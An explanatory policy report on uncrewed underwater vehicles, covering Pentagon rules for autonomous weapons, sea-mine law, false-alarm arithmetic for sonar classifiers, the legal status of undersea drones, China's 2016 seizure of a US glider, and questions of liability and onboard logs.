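A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is a specific group, but a general type of target is not. An order to sink one named frigate could therefore keep a UUV's weapon semi-autonomous, provided the vehicle can recognise that frigate. An order to sink any submarine of a certain type would make the weapon autonomous.

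Even a target defined as a specific group can become ambiguous with time. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it's unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. The same question could arise for a UUV days after its target was selected. A flotilla steaming at 15 knots can be 670 km away a day after the commander selected it, and some of its ships may have left while others joined.

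Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, targets or operating environment requires a new review. A UUV approved for one sea could need one if it is then sent to another with different traffic.

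A submerged UUV without a communication link would need the full senior review even if it fired only to defend itself. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. But "operator-supervised" means that people can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, and nobody can do that without a link to the vehicle.

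The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon out of contact can only end the engagement. Staying within the permitted area also depends on an accurate position estimate. A UUV with a false terrain fix 2.5 km from its true position could attack a ship 2 km outside the area while calculating that the ship was inside.

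Two other requirements are hard to meet for a vehicle that receives no messages. Tests before fielding must show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found during operations. It's hard to see how a vehicle could meet this requirement except on a short mission. The department's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. An automatic shutdown might satisfy this for a UUV on a month-long mission, but it can act only on problems that the vehicle itself detects.

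The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The previous version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. A UUV that followed a submarine and reported its position would need no approval under these rules, even if a ship then attacked based on that report. The directive also excludes mines, which matters a great deal under water.

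WMUK's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 report by the GAO, the congressional auditor that also examined the Orca programme. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, don't always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. Some of the projects involved target recognition. This doesn't establish that any project avoided the weapons review, but it is a reason not to assume that written requirements are followed in practice.

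### The missing sentence about lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if communications failed or deteriorated, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under this rule, a UUV that lost its link could finish an attack on a chosen ship but could not choose another itself.

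The 2023 text drops this sentence. The equivalent paragraph now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode intended to work as an autonomous weapon. "Communications degradation" now appears only in the glossary, as one possible cause of failure.

The practical difference between the 2012 and 2023 texts is limited. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under the 2023 text. The 2012 rule wasn't an absolute ban either, because officials at the same level could approve weapons that fell outside it through a similar review.

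The deleted sentence was still useful because it specified exactly what the weapon must not do when contact failed. Designers now have to work this out from the definitions, and an official can approve the weapon without departing from an explicit rule about lost contact.

Officials presented the revision as minor. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive's core was unchanged, and Inside Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who led the work, as calling it "not a major policy change". The new text is stricter in some respects. The 2012 version required weapons to complete their attacks within an intended time, and the 2023 version adds an intended area.

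### The update ordered in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security described the review as still under way in late July. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), published on 2 December, mentions no revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the memo concerns the creation of a new military command. No changes to the 2023 wording are publicly established.

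The presidential memorandum gives some idea of what an update should contain. The AI that national security agencies adopt must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do this while a vehicle is out of contact, so a strict reading would rule out AI that chooses targets on such a vehicle. A looser reading would allow it if people could monitor and correct the system between missions. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, so the looser reading seems more likely to prevail.

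The memorandum also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Commanders would then answer for a UUV's attack even if they could not have stopped it.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes more specific rules that a Senate committee approved in its June draft of the annual defence bill. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and provide adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how weapons selected targets, and of failures and near misses. An armed UUV out of contact couldn't comply if supervision has to be possible throughout a mission, but the rule would change little if supervision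 is required only when a link exists. Congress can still change the draft before it becomes law.

### Mines that choose their targets

For well over a century, navies have used weapons that attack without a further order. The simplest sea mine explodes when a ship touches it. More advanced mines respond to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure, and an encapsulated torpedo launches from its capsule to pursue a target.

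The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979 and has since been retired, was a lightweight torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It listened for passing vessels and used their sounds to tell submarines from surface ships, which it was designed to ignore. When it classified a contact as a submarine within range, it released the torpedo without needing anyone's approval, and the torpedo homed in on its target. The planned successor, Hammerhead, holds a newer torpedo, and the Navy intends to lay it from large UUVs such as the Orca.

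CAPTOR fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive would not cover it, but only because it excludes mines, a term the glossary doesn't define. Suppose a UUV carrying a torpedo settles on the seabed, listens for three weeks and fires at a passing submarine. Senior officials would have to approve it twice if the Navy classed it as an armed vehicle, but the directive would not apply if the Navy classed it as a mine. Pentagon lawyers would probably not accept that something able to move away under its own power is a mine, but the directive's wording leaves room for dispute.

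A UUV also makes consequential decisions when it lays mines, even though it fires nothing. On the 30-day mission described earlier, a well-calibrated vehicle arrived 0.9 km from its intended position, and one with a typical commercial speed log arrived 3.9 km away. An error of 3.9 km could put a minefield across a channel that the navy had told merchant ships was safe, and the vehicle would still report that it had laid every mine correctly.

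### The rules of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is still the main treaty on sea mines. It covers "automatic contact mines", the type that explodes on touch, and also has a rule for torpedoes. Its main provisions are:

- Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.
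- States may not lay mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping.
- States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. They must do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time and, if they stop watching them, must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.
- After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines.

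As worded, most of these rules did not apply to CAPTOR because it was not a contact mine, but the rule on torpedoes applied to the torpedo it carried. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of naval law that experts drew up in 1994, extends similar duties to mines in general.

The law accepts weapons that attack when nobody is watching, as supporters of armed UUVs can argue from this history, but on conditions that suit a weapon that stays in one place. If a moored torpedo can reach 7 km, it endangers about 150 km² of sea, and a navy can warn ships to keep out. A UUV that travels 67 km a day could be anywhere within about 14,000 km² after one day and 350,000 km² after five. A warning covering that much sea would be useless to shipping, and a smaller one would help an enemy find the vehicle.

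The one-hour rule for unanchored mines is a closer comparison. Delegates in 1907 worried that mines would drift into the path of ships uninvolved in the war. If the same limit applied to a UUV, its permission to attack would lapse an hour after it lost contact. One could object that a UUV steers rather than drifts, which is fair as long as its navigation works. Confining the vehicle to a small, announced area would address most of the concern, but it would also give up much of the advantage of mobility.

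### CLAWS and the Harbin test

There is little public evidence that any state has gone beyond mines. In 2020, *New Scientist* reported on a US Navy project called CLAWS, based on the Navy's budget documents. The documents described an autonomous undersea weapon system for clandestine use that would extend the reach of large UUVs and add attacks to their missions. They are good evidence of what the Navy wanted to fund, but they gave no trial results and did not specify whether a person would approve each target.

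In July 2021, the *South China Morning Post* reported on a paper by researchers at Harbin Engineering University in China. According to the newspaper, the team had tested a UUV at sea in 2010, apparently in the Taiwan Strait. The vehicle reportedly found a dummy submarine with its sonar, identified it as a target and fired a torpedo at it without human instructions.

If the report is accurate, a vehicle carried out the whole sequence more than 15 years ago. But the only evidence is one newspaper's account of one paper by the vehicle's developers. A planned test against a dummy also doesn't cover the harder part of the task, which is holding fire when the contact is a trawler, a whale or a friendly submarine. The test provides no false-alarm rate and doesn't show that the Chinese navy has such a vehicle in service.

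According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

### One hostile contact in 200

A classifier can have impressive test results and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a UUV listens for enemy vessels in busy water, where only 1 contact in 200 is hostile. Its classifier correctly flags 95% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags just 1% of the others. Out of 20,000 contacts:

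| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 199 | 294 |
| No alarm | 5 | 19,701 | 19,706 |

Only 95 of the 294 alarms, or about 32%, are correct, so a vehicle that fired at every alarm would attack roughly two innocent contacts for each hostile one. If it met ten contacts a day, it would have about three false alarms in a 30-day mission and correctly flag one or two hostile contacts.

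In symbols, if h is the share of contacts that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is:

P(hostile | alarm) = d·h / ( d·h + f·(1 − h) )

The result depends heavily on h, which is a fact about the sea and not about the classifier. With the same classifier:

| Hostile share of contacts | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
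| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 200 | 32% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.5% |

A navy could make the classifier more cautious, so that it flagged only 0.1% of innocent contacts but also detected only 70% of hostile ones. Then 78% of alarms would be correct. For 99% of alarms to be correct while still detecting 95% of hostile contacts, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 21,000. By the 3/T rule used earlier for endurance trials, demonstrating that rate would take about 62,000 innocent contacts without a false alarm.

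Listening a second time helps if the errors are independent. With the same error rates, a second listen would cut the 199 false alarms to about 2 and keep 90 of the 95 correct ones, so 98% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But some ships sound like the target and will still sound like it ten minutes later. If a fifth of the false alarms came from such ships, about 41 would remain after the second listen, and only 69% of alarms would be correct. A different sensor should help more than a second listen with the same one.

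All of this assumes that a sensor can detect whether a vessel is hostile. Sonar may identify an engine or a propeller, but whether an attack is lawful also depends on whose vessel it is, whether its country is at war, and whether it has surrendered. When a ceasefire begins, no vessel counts as hostile (h = 0), so every alarm is false even though the classifier works as well as before.

Better AI could improve the classification, but it can't easily make up for missing recordings, and navies try hard to prevent others from recording their newest submarines. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling frontier systems "simply not reliable enough" for this use. His judgement concerned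 general-purpose models, so it doesn't establish how well a specialised sonar classifier works. No navy has published the error rates needed to assess that.

### The case for permitting attacks

The naval case begins with the fact that there are few civilian submarines. A UUV waiting in deep water for a large submerged target would therefore encounter fewer civilian vessels than one watching a shipping lane, which could move it from the third row of the table above to the first. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer who taught at the Naval War College, makes a similar argument about the law. He argues that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants may be lawful where there are no civilians, so lawyers should judge its use rather than ban the technology.

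This argument is good but covers less than it seems to. Most submarines that a UUV meets may be military but not enemies, since neutral and friendly submarines use the same deep water. Navies assign their own submarines separate areas to keep them apart, but this protects a friendly crew only if both the crew and the UUV know their own positions. A friendly submarine with damaged navigation could wander into the UUV's area, and the damage could also change how it sounds.

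Supporters also argue that requiring fresh approval before a UUV fires gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming can prevent an attack even if the enemy hasn't found the vehicle. This is true, and it's a strong reason for a navy not to depend on such vehicles for a task that must not fail. It is a weaker reason to remove the requirement, because the navy can still use other options, including crewed submarines, if an attack doesn't happen, but it can't undo a torpedo strike on the wrong vessel.

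Another argument for arming UUVs is that they reduce the risk to sailors. An ambush near an enemy port is among the most dangerous jobs for a submarine, and a UUV puts no crew in danger. Having no crew also removes one cause of hasty attacks. A captain who thinks another submarine is about to fire may shoot first to save the people on board, but a navy can program a UUV not to fire in self-defence, even if the vehicle is lost as a result. This second advantage disappears if the navy allows the vehicle to defend itself with torpedoes.

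When a UUV leaves port, the commander chooses the area, the type of target and the period, much as an officer who lays a minefield does. The comparison is sound for a few hours in a well-watched area. It gets weaker over several weeks, because the orders go out of date and the commander knows less and less about what the vehicle will meet. Under the Pentagon's definitions, choosing a type of target isn't the same as selecting a target.

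### The case against

Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argues that machines can't reliably distinguish lawful targets or weigh harm to civilians, that they lack the compassion that sometimes makes people hold fire, and that there may be no one accountable for what they do.

Parts of this objection apply poorly to attacks on submarines, because a captain who fires at a sonar contact never sees the crew either, and a submerged submarine has few ways to signal surrender. The objection is much stronger for attacks on surface ships. They may carry civilians or shipwreck survivors, and their crews can signal in ways that a person at a periscope would understand but a sonar classifier would miss. Human Rights Watch could also reply that, unlike the vehicle, a captain who sees no crew still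 knows about the war and can doubt an order.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower position, which it set out in 2021. It wants new binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to apply force against persons. It would regulate the rest by limiting:

- their targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
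- how long, over what area and on what scale they operate
- the situations of use, for example to places without civilians.

It would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

An anti-submarine ambush could meet the first three limits. An enemy submarine is military by nature, and a navy could confine the vehicle to deep water for two days. But a vehicle out of contact can't meet the supervision requirement. Taken literally, that requirement would also rule out CAPTOR, so states that rely on mines have a reason to resist it. A state could accept every other limit and argue that a very small area and a very short time should substitute for supervision. That seems the most defensible version of the naval position, though it supports something close to a minefield, not a UUV that hunts for weeks.

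Escalation is a separate worry, and the usual comparison with mines is little help in assessing it. A UUV that sinks a neutral submarine during a crisis could start a war that neither government wanted. If the submarine carries nuclear missiles, its owner may mistake the loss for the start of an attack on its deterrent. The owner would have to judge quickly whether a person had ordered the attack, and the UUV's own government might not know that it had happened. Limiting the permission to declared wars reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because other states' submarines keep sailing while two countries fight.

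States have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have lasted more than a decade, partly because states disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

### Asking before firing

A UUV could also carry a torpedo and wait for a person to approve each target. Some aerial drones already work this way. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission, but that an operator has made the final decision to attack. This approval requires a communication link, which a submerged vehicle usually lacks.

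Suppose a UUV detects a sound and classifies it as an enemy submarine. The UUV releases a buoy that reports the contact by satellite, then rises close to the surface to listen for a reply by very low frequency radio. If the exchange takes ten minutes, a submarine moving at 10 knots will have travelled 3 km. The submarine may still be within range, but the buoy's transmission could have revealed that something is there.

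The person ashore would see little of the scene beyond the vehicle's summary, and approving whatever the classifier flagged would not remove any false alarms. But people can contribute information the vehicle lacks, such as where friendly submarines are, which neutral ships are nearby and whether the war is still on. If that let them reject nine in ten of the 199 false alarms in the earlier example, about 83% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 32%.

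A navy that considers even this exchange too revealing could unlock the weapon for 48 hours at a time with a one-way coded broadcast, like the daily "orders still valid" message described earlier. But the sender would not be selecting a particular target, so the weapon would still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The sender also could not tell if the vehicle had mistaken a trawler for a submarine.

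## Borders, seizure and legal responsibility

An unarmed vehicle can also break the law, and its owner may not find out until weeks later. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state can claim a territorial sea up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) wide. "Submarines and other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface there and show their flag, according to UNCLOS Debate's *Article 20*. A submerged vehicle that drifts a kilometre over that boundary breaks this rule even if everything on board works as designed.

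### The surfacing rule

The rule dates from a 1958 treaty that also binds the United States, which has not joined the 1982 convention. UNCLOS Debate notes an exception for straits used for international navigation, where submarines may stay submerged because that is how they normally travel.

An undersea vehicle that surfaces in a foreign territorial sea may still be there unlawfully. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", which lets them cross a territorial sea without stopping as long as they don't threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. In its handbook for commanders, the U.S. Navy (2022) lists activities that end this right, including research, surveys and the launch or recovery of any military device. A vehicle that surfaces and shows a flag but keeps mapping the seabed is still in breach. The handbook also allows ships in innocent passage to deploy uncrewed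 systems if these follow the passage rules, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on launching military devices.

A coastal state that doubts a passage is innocent should first tell the vessel why and give it a reasonable chance to correct its conduct. The state may use force where necessary. A submerged UUV can't receive a radio warning and probably wouldn't understand an acoustic one, so it would appear to be ignoring both.

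Using a vehicle for scientific research can be illegal much further out. A coastal state can require permission for marine scientific research in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that coastal states can't regulate military surveys there. On that view, a navy could measure salinity with a glider without asking, even where a university would need permission to make the same measurements with the same glider.

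### Warship, vessel or equipment

Much of a UUV's legal position depends on how the law classifies it. The table gives a simplified summary of the consequences in peacetime, based mainly on *From technology to law*, an article about armed sea drones.

| Status | Immune from foreign seizure? | Right of innocent passage? | If another state attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes, on the surface | May count as an armed attack, which permits self-defence |
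| Other government ship on non-commercial service | Yes | Yes, on the surface | Less clear |
| Equipment or weapon | Not from its status alone, but perhaps through its link to the state | No | May still be an unlawful use of force |

The convention never defines "ship" (Liliansa, 2025, *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*), and other treaties define it in different ways. Park (2026) compares two of these definitions in *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*. The collision regulations cover craft used, or capable of being used, "as a means of transportation on water", while the main treaty on pollution from ships expressly includes submersibles. A UUV could therefore be a ship under the pollution treaty but not under the collision regulations.

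The convention defines a "warship" as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Lawyers disagree about whether that crew has to be on board.

The US Navy holds that people may command and crew a warship remotely. The second edition of the *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare from the US Naval War College, goes further. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), a vessel that operates independently of human decisions may still have a commander and crew on another ship or ashore. The manual treats expendable drones packed with explosives as weapons, not warships.

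Both sides appeal to the 1856 Paris Declaration's ban on privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, one of the manual's original authors, argues in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that the ban was meant to put fighting ships under military discipline, so the crew's location doesn't matter. *From technology to law* uses the ban to explain why the convention requires a crew, but concludes that the crew must be physically present, which would mean that no uncrewed craft can be a warship.

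The argument from discipline is persuasive for a remotely steered vehicle but weaker for a UUV on a 30-day mission without contact, because its "crew" can't give it orders or find out where it is. A submarine out of contact is still under command because its captain is aboard. A UUV would be under command only in the sense that an officer approved its orders before departure, which is far from the usual meaning of "command".

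Heintschel von Heinegg reports that the experts updating the San Remo Manual were also divided, with considerable opposition to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls the American position an egregious attempt to make international law alone. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles and the Normative Gaps of UNCLOS 1982* (Puspitawati, Susanto and colleagues, 2026) still describes UUVs as a significant challenge for anyone interpreting the convention.

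In practice, each state classifies its own vehicles, though other states don't have to accept the classification. In Britain, the Registrar of Ministry of Defence shipping decides a system's category at registration, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*. Owners should get this decision before departure, since it determines whether the vehicle may enter foreign waters even on the surface.

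### How far to stay from a border

Suppose a vehicle plans to pass 3 km outside a foreign territorial sea, and its position uncertainty is 2 km. The risk of crossing the border depends on what "2 km" means. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the vehicle has a 6.7% chance of being over the border if 2 km is one standard deviation, about 0.16% if the error stays within 2 km 95% of the time, and about 3 in a million if 2 km is three standard deviations. The mission orders should therefore specify which definition the planner has to use.

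If the standard deviation of position error is 2 km, the three-standard-deviation margin in the example orders for the 30-day mission requires the vehicle to stay at least 6 km from the border. A route 3 km away is therefore too close.

The margin also has to grow after each position fix. If steady speed and heading errors dominate, it is:

M(t) = 3 · √( σ₀² + (g · t)² )

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the fix, g is the standard deviation added per day, and t is the number of days since the fix. For a vehicle that covers 67 km a day, a heading error of a third of a degree adds about 0.4 km a day. With a satellite fix, σ₀ is small enough to ignore.

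| Days since last fix | Standard deviation | Margin needed | Chance of being over the border on a route 3 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 km | 1.2 km | Negligible |
| 2.5 | 1.0 km | 3.0 km | 0.13% |
| 5 | 2.0 km | 6.0 km | 6.7% |
| 10 | 4.0 km | 12.0 km | 23% |

The planned route is therefore acceptable for the first two and a half days after a fix. The planner has to use the uncertainty the vehicle will have at each point on the route, rather than its current uncertainty. If the vehicle follows the border from day five to day seven, the margin has to widen from 6 km to 8.4 km, so the route should slant away from the border.

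The margin grows much faster when the seabed is out of sonar range, because an unknown current with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s adds 8.6 km of position uncertainty a day. A 3 km margin becomes too small in less than three hours, and after a day the vehicle needs a margin of 26 km, which is more than the full width of a territorial sea.

The simplest remedy is for the vehicle to get a position fix just before it nears the border. If it can't, it should skip the survey lines closest to the border. A margin based on calculated uncertainty does not protect against a false fix that the vehicle treats as accurate. States may also disagree about where the border is. Unless the owner intends to challenge the neighbour's claim, the vehicle should measure its margin from whichever line is further out.

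### The glider seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders in the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles (93 km) north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. One had just completed a pre-programmed survey, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) gives the American account of what followed, all of it within 500 yards (about 460 m). A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat, which took one of the gliders. The Bowditch's crew demanded it back by radio, but the Chinese crew ignored the demands, announced that they were returning to normal operations and left.

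China's defence ministry described the event differently. It said that a naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships, and that the Chinese side identified it as American only after the examination (Xinhua, *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner*, 2016). The ministry also objected to US military surveys in what it called Chinese waters.

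A Chinese naval vessel handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin near where China had seized it. The Pentagon dated the return to 19 December, while China's statement, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *China Returns Drone*, put it at midday on 20 December. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy.

The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", which no other state may seize. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016) defended this claim in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*. They accepted that the glider wasn't a warship, because it had no crew, but argued that it was immune as a government craft on non-commercial service. Both later helped write the first *Newport Manual*, which lets states designate uncrewed systems as warships, although the convention's wording hadn't changed.

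In *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*, Yan (2016) replied that the navy used such vehicles for reconnaissance and submarine warfare, not transport, and would class the glider as a "machine", "robot" or "military device" without immunity.

Yan has a reasonable point about the word "transportation", since a glider carries only its own instruments. But even if the glider had no immunity, China would need a legal reason to take another state's property. The safety explanation is weak, because the glider's own ship was a few hundred metres away and had come to retrieve it, and the Pentagon described the glider as clearly marked.

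China didn't claim jurisdiction over the site of the seizure either. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) notes that the site lay outside the "nine-dash line" that China draws around its claims in the South China Sea. NBR's *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* concludes that the seizure was a purely political act. That seems right, so better legal paperwork for the glider probably wouldn't have prevented it. The two governments settled the matter between themselves, so no court ruled on the glider's status.

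### What a vehicle should do when approached

The 2016 case is a useful test for rules about capture because friendly and unfriendly vessels were both close to the glider, and it had no obvious way to distinguish a Chinese boat from an American one.

When a ship approaches a submerged vehicle in waters where the vehicle may lawfully be, continuing is the best default. Near a border, the vehicle may have crossed the line without detecting it, and the ship may be trying to warn it. Turning towards the open sea is then sensible even if the vehicle can't interpret the warning, because the turn would correct any breach.

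**Fleeing** might have worked in 2016. A boat travelling at 10 knots covers 460 m in about 90 seconds. A vehicle that began diving at the Autosub's 0.2 m/s as soon as the boat set out would be 18 m down when the boat arrived. But a vehicle that dived whenever a boat came near would also dive away from its own recovery crew. Operators could program it to dive only if it received no coded signal from its own ship, but a faulty receiver would then make it very hard to recover. Diving may also endanger people who have already put a line around the vehicle.

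The law requires undersea vehicles to surface in a foreign territorial sea. Surfacing also opens the satellite link, so people can take over the decision. On the high seas, there is no general duty to surface, and doing so mainly makes capture easier. The Bowditch's crew could see the seizure and use the radio but still couldn't stop it, so contact with people does not guarantee a better outcome.

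**Erasing data** would have achieved little in 2016. The Pentagon described the system as unclassified, and White and Roskar describe such gliders as scientific instruments that their manufacturer sells commercially. If harmless approaches are ten times as common as captures, a vehicle that erased its data at every approach would erase it needlessly ten times out of 11. It would be better to encrypt survey data as the vehicle collects it, so that only people ashore can decrypt it. A captor then couldn't read the data, and no data would be lost in a false alarm. The vehicle still needs readable maps and orders to navigate, so a preset rule might allow it to erase those once someone has lifted it out of the water.

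Scuttling would have destroyed a glider that came back within five days, and might have injured the boat's crew. It wouldn't have changed who owned the wreck, because the US Navy holds that sunken state craft keep their immunity and remain the flag state's property. The vehicle should not have the authority to scuttle itself when anyone is alongside.

Owners who call a vehicle a warship to deter capture increase the risk for both sides, because an attack on a warship can justify self-defence. Kraska and Pedrozo wanted the United States to warn that it would treat future interference with its survey ships as a hostile act. If that policy applied to every unattended glider, a small boat's crew could start a military confrontation over a commercially available instrument.

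### Who is answerable

A state is responsible for what its navy does, whether or not a person on duty made the mistake. Immunity protects a naval vehicle from foreign courts and seizure, but it doesn't remove the state's liability. Article 31 of the convention makes the flag state responsible for damage to a coastal state when a warship or other government ship breaks the rules on passage. A company's vehicle has no such immunity, and Liliansa notes that foreign jurisdiction may apply to it.

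After a collision, the first issue would be whether the collision regulations applied. They require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. According to Park, the Royal Navy's guiding principle for uncrewed craft is that their combined awareness must at least equal that of a crewed vessel of similar size and purpose. A glider can't meet that standard. Kraska and Pedrozo cited the collision regulations against China for coming too close to the American glider, but if the regulations protect the glider as a vessel, it must also keep a lookout.

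Article 113 requires states to make it an offence for a ship flying their flag, or a person under their jurisdiction, to break a cable beneath the high seas "wilfully or through culpable negligence". Because a UUV can't act wilfully or negligently, a court would have to examine what people did. If a vehicle damaged a cable while settling on the seabed after a fault, a prosecutor might ask whether the planners had loaded a cable chart and prohibited landings near cables.

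Investigators would also have to find out whose vehicle it was. Under an 1884 treaty on submarine cables, naval officers may ask the captain of a suspected ship, other than a warship, for papers proving its nationality, but a UUV has no one aboard to ask. Park lists deniability among the features of attacks on undersea infrastructure, and an unmarked vehicle that leaves the area submerged makes denial easier.

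Within the owner's organisation, responsibility for an incursion depends on which decision caused it. The commander should answer for approving a route 3 km from a border with a standard deviation of 2 km. The operator should answer for entering the wrong boundary. If the software ignored a correctly entered limit, the manufacturer may be at fault, but whether it has to pay depends on its contract and national law. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* can protect a military supplier that followed precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

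Failures often have several causes. The Autosub's compass failure, for example, involved both a planning mistake and a software bug. If the vehicle had crossed a border while off course, both the operators and the software's developers would have contributed to the crossing.

It is unclear who holds some legal duties on an autonomous vessel, such as the duty of a ship's master to help people in distress. Park reports that the Royal Navy expects remotely controlled craft to meet such duties as far as their capabilities allow, but has deferred guidance for fully autonomous ships until the capability exists.

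### What onboard logs can establish

A log can show which orders and software the vehicle carried, what its sensors measured, which faults it detected and which action it chose. Recording 100 bytes every second for 30 days takes about 260 megabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle. Raw sonar data takes more space but is often more useful, because investigators can match it to a better map after the mission.

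The recorded position is only the vehicle's estimate. Suppose the log puts a vehicle 3 km outside a border on day four. On day five it surfaces, and a satellite fix shows it is 4 km closer to the coast than it had calculated. If the error grew steadily from zero, it was 3.2 km on day four, so the vehicle was 200 m inside the border. If an unmeasured current caused the whole error on day five, the vehicle was still 3 km outside on day four. The position log alone can't show which happened, though recorded soundings might.

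Logs also contain little evidence of what people knew. To judge whether a commander was negligent, investigators would need the planning files, the test results and any warnings from the manufacturer. The owner should keep these ashore so that they survive if the vehicle is lost.

The coastal state has good reason to distrust a log that the vehicle's owner has had time to edit, as does the owner if the coastal state has held the vehicle for days. A secure chip that signs each entry as the vehicle records it would make later changes detectable, but it couldn't show that the sensor readings were accurate. A navy can also refuse to release the log of a covert mission, leaving the coastal state to rely on its own sonar recordings or, if it has seized the vehicle, on the vehicle itself.
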